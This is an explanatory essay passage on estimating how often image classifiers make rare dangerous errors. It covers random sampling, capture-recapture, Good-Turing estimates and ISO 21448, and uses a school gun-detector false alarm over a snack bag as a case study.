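A random sample can limit the rate of dangerous errors even if it contains none, and even if nobody has described the failure modes behind them. If a fraction p of deployment images lead to such errors, the chance of seeing none in n independent random images is

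(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If dangerous errors occur at rate p, the chance of finding none in n images falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n images contain no dangerous error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no dangerous error in 3 million images, the limit is about one in a million.

For the food app, checking 3 million images would take one person about 4,700 hours. Attenberg and colleagues similarly say that people may have to check millions of a capable model's confident answers to find a single error.

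The rule requires that the images resemble those in deployment, that they are independent, and that the people checking them recognise errors. Independence is easy to overlook. For example, a camera that records one frame per second produces 3 million frames in five weeks, but nearly all of them show the same corridor. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) raises this objection to field tests of self-driving cars, because the statistics assume random, independent failures but every copy of a program has the same defects.

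A search that finds nothing gives no such limit. Suppose participants spend a month looking for dangerous errors in the food app and never think of marzipan. They would report the same result whether marzipan made up one image in a million or one in a hundred. The rule of three works because every deployment image has a known chance of entering the sample, but nobody knows the chance that a participant will look at a given image. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a related concern that AI systems in general may have too many possible inputs to search thoroughly for catastrophic behaviour.

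An organiser can test how well participants find errors by hiding known ones in the pool. If participants find 15 of 20 hidden errors, they are good at finding errors of that kind, but they may still be poor at finding others.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* examines whether testers can concentrate on rare cases and still estimate how often failures occur in normal operation. They can if they know each image's chance of selection. For example, a search tool might go through 10 million deployment images and pick out the 20,000 that look most like marzipan fruit. People check all of these and find eight errors. They also check a random 1% of the remaining images, about 99,800, and find none.

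By the rule of three, the unflagged images could still include about 300 pictures of marzipan, so the prevalence is somewhere between 0.8 and 31 per million. After about 120,000 checks, the developer has a good lower limit but a weak upper one. With search tools, it takes little work to show that a kind of image is at least fairly common, but much more to show that it is rare.

### Estimating how many failure modes remain

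Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. Software testers use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults their inspectors have missed.

Suppose two teams search independently for a classifier's failure modes. One finds 60, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 60 modes, or a third. If it found a third of all modes, its 50 imply a total of 150:

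total = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different modes, so the estimate is that 60 remain unfound.

This assumes that one team finding a mode does not make the other team more or less likely to find it. But the teams may start with the same popular labels, use the same search tool or follow the same advice. If this led them to share 40 modes instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 75 in all, with only five unfound. A large overlap can mean that the teams have found nearly all the modes, or only that they searched in similar ways. If the teams instead divided the labels between them, they would share few modes and the estimate would be too high.

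The estimate also misses any mode that neither team would look for. If another 500 modes required knowledge of, say, West African funerals, and no one on either team had it, the two lists would still have 60 and 50 modes, with 20 shared.

More elaborate methods allow for some of these differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies several capture-recapture models to bug reports from crowds of testers. In the simplest, all bugs are equally easy to find and all testers are equally likely to find them, while another lets both vary. In a worked example, six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch. The more flexible model estimated a total of 24, but it can't account for bugs that no tester could have found.

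To use capture-recapture, the CATS4ML organisers would need a list of confirmed failure modes for each participant. The duplicate count can't replace that list because it counts matching pairs, and two participants could find the same failure mode by submitting different paintings of birds. Some duplicates may also come from one person uploading the same pair twice, and many of the pairs were not errors.

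A more basic problem with measuring risk by the number of missing modes is that the count ignores how serious each one is. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a paper on software defects, gives the example of one defect on the sign-in screen, which threatens more users than ten behind an obscure menu. Similarly, 60 unfound failure modes could all be trivial, or they could include a serious one such as marzipan.

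The alternative is to estimate how likely the next image is to reveal something new. *STADS* (2018) does this for fuzzing, a method that tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It uses the Good-Turing estimator,

chance of something new = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour that have appeared exactly once. Suppose people check 100,000 random images and sort the errors into kinds, and 12 kinds appear once. The chance that the next image shows a new kind of error is about 12 in 100,000, so the developer should expect another after about 8,300 images. The figure depends on how finely people sort the errors, because narrower categories produce more kinds with a single example.

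*An Upper Bound on the Probability* uses the same estimator but samples from a program's users, and states that "the sampling distribution is where the meaning lies". Applied to challenge submissions, the estimator would predict how soon participants will submit something new. A developer needs a random sample of users' images to learn what those users will encounter.

### When every surprise is rare

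Even if people fix every error they find, the risk may hardly fall. Koopman (2018) shows this with two hypothetical self-driving cars. Both meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and complete a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
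| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

If the distribution of surprises is heavy-tailed, a large share of them belong to many kinds that are each very rare. Engineers then fix about 1,000 faults and make the car only 1% safer.

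The Good-Turing estimator would distinguish the two cars. With 100 kinds, practically none would appear exactly once in a billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would, which gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure. A developer can therefore check how often the errors in a random sample repeat. If nearly all are of different kinds, fixing them one at a time will achieve little.

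The argument depends on each fix removing one kind of surprise without affecting the others. But retraining an image classifier can help with many kinds at once, or it can cause new errors. It is also unclear how heavy the tail is for real classifiers. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide, and the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues sorted are too few to settle the question for image classifiers.

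*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post by Koopman, recommends using surprises seen on the road to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. Koopman also wants vehicles to detect when they are facing something new and stay safe. A classifier would need some warning other than its confidence score to detect this.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.

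ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), an early version of the standard that replaced it in 2022, divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are safe. Area 2 contains the known unsafe scenarios and Area 3 the unknown unsafe ones. When engineers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and they can then fix it or restrict the use of the system. Finding a misclassified image in a public challenge similarly turns an unknown error into a known one. Under the 2019 text, designers should also consider wrong outputs that a component reports with high confidence, since the rest of the system may already ignore those with low confidence.

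Finding more scenarios does not show how large Area 3 still is. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires engineers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The paper adds that engineers must allow for conditions that tend to occur together. If low sun and icy roads often coincide, multiplying their separate probabilities would understate how often a car meets both.

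The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given distance, and then a test result that would show the system meets it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives emergency braking as an example. Field data show how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, and the hazard from unwanted braking has to be rarer than those collisions. If there were one rear-end collision per 10 million kilometres (an invented figure), the rule of three would require 30 million kilometres without a hazardous braking event.

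*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough unknown hazards to be highly confident, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used both statistical and qualitative methods to get approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions with a person ready to take over.

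The 2022 edition added a chapter on monitoring after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

### A snack bag and a gun detector

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a program called Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The object was a bag of Doritos belonging to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was waiting with three friends after football practice. Police handcuffed the boys at gunpoint and found no weapon.

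The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's program searched images from 7,000 school cameras. A member of the company's staff reviewed the image the program flagged and sent it to the school system. The company blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still think it looked like a gun. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company cited privacy and did not release the picture, so outsiders can't ask a panel of raters whether it looks like a gun.

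The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* gives the complaint's version of events, which no court has ruled on. The program gave the alert 90% confidence. Three officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the local police. The principal's reasons are in dispute. The school system first said she had not known about the cancellation, but Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was notified.

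If the 90% figure is right, this was a confident false positive, and a challenge might well have found it. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its program distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Students in a challenge could have held phones, umbrellas and drills in front of the cameras at different times of day, and they would probably have tried snack bags too. They could also have photographed the same bag in several people's hands to test whether the person's appearance affected the result. Allen's family suspected racial bias, but WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that a state investigation did not find it.

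A challenge would not have shown how often the program raised false alarms in normal use. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites a state inspector general's finding that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives that needed no police response. This is a share of alerts, so it does not give the error rate per image. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer said there were 12 false positives a day. Assuming each of the 7,000 cameras supplied one frame per second, that would be about one false alarm per 50 million frames. Nearly all alerts can be false even at such a low rate, because frames that show guns in schools are even rarer.

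Alerts also don't show which guns the program missed. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. If that gun was never in the cameras' view, no classifier could have recognised it. Testing for misses would require staged scenes with replica guns. Raising the confidence threshold to avoid false alarms from snack bags might cause the program to miss more guns.

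The harm at Kenwood depended heavily on how people handled the classifier's error. A company employee approved it, and although school staff corrected it within minutes, the police came because someone else acted on the cancelled alert. A drill might have exposed that weakness, though no collection of misclassified images could have. Staff could have sent a harmless alert through the system, cancelled it and checked who still responded.

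Such drills matter because small lapses add up. If there really were 12 false alerts a day and staff mishandled only one in 1,000, there would be about four unnecessary police responses a year. Koopman has a similar worry about self-driving cars, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance by people an "unlikely hero" but wants the industry to take seriously how well it works.

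### What the evidence can support at release

Found errors can justify refusing or restricting a release. A few confirmed cases of marzipan labelled "fruit" are enough reason to stop advertising the food app to people with nut allergies, even if nobody knows how common such pictures are. But a lack of found errors, or a high score on previously found ones, isn't enough to justify a release.

To approve the app for people with allergies, the developer needs a limit on the remaining risk. Suppose the developer will accept a cost of 100 per million images from marzipan errors, compared with 9,500 now. At 10,000 per error, the app could make only one such error in 100 million images. To show this by random sampling, the developer would have to check 300 million images and find no such errors, which would take about 467,000 hours.

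Reducing the harm from each error is more practical. In an example from the 2019 version of ISO 21448, engineers limit how hard and how long an emergency braking system can brake, so that a false alarm does less damage. The food app could tell users with allergies to check the ingredients whenever it answers "fruit" for something that might be a sweet. If 99 out of 100 users then noticed the almonds, the average harm per error would fall from 10,000 to 100, and the harm per million images to 95.

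The developer would have to test that 99%, but this takes far fewer trials. If 300 randomly chosen users saw the warning and none missed the almonds, the rule of three would put the rate of misses below 1%. A challenge supplies pictures that fooled the app, and the trials should use these because they may also fool people, as the snack bag apparently fooled Omnilert's reviewer.

The 2019 text also allows "conditional acceptance", a middle course between release and refusal. It applies when testers have seen potentially hazardous behaviour but some evidence suggests that the risk is not unreasonable, which the developer must then show by a set date. For a classifier, the conditions might be a small group of users, a person who checks dangerous labels and continued random sampling of images. The sampling should cover the whole year, because marzipan fruit is a Christmas sweet in many places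 and a July estimate of its prevalence could be far too low for December.
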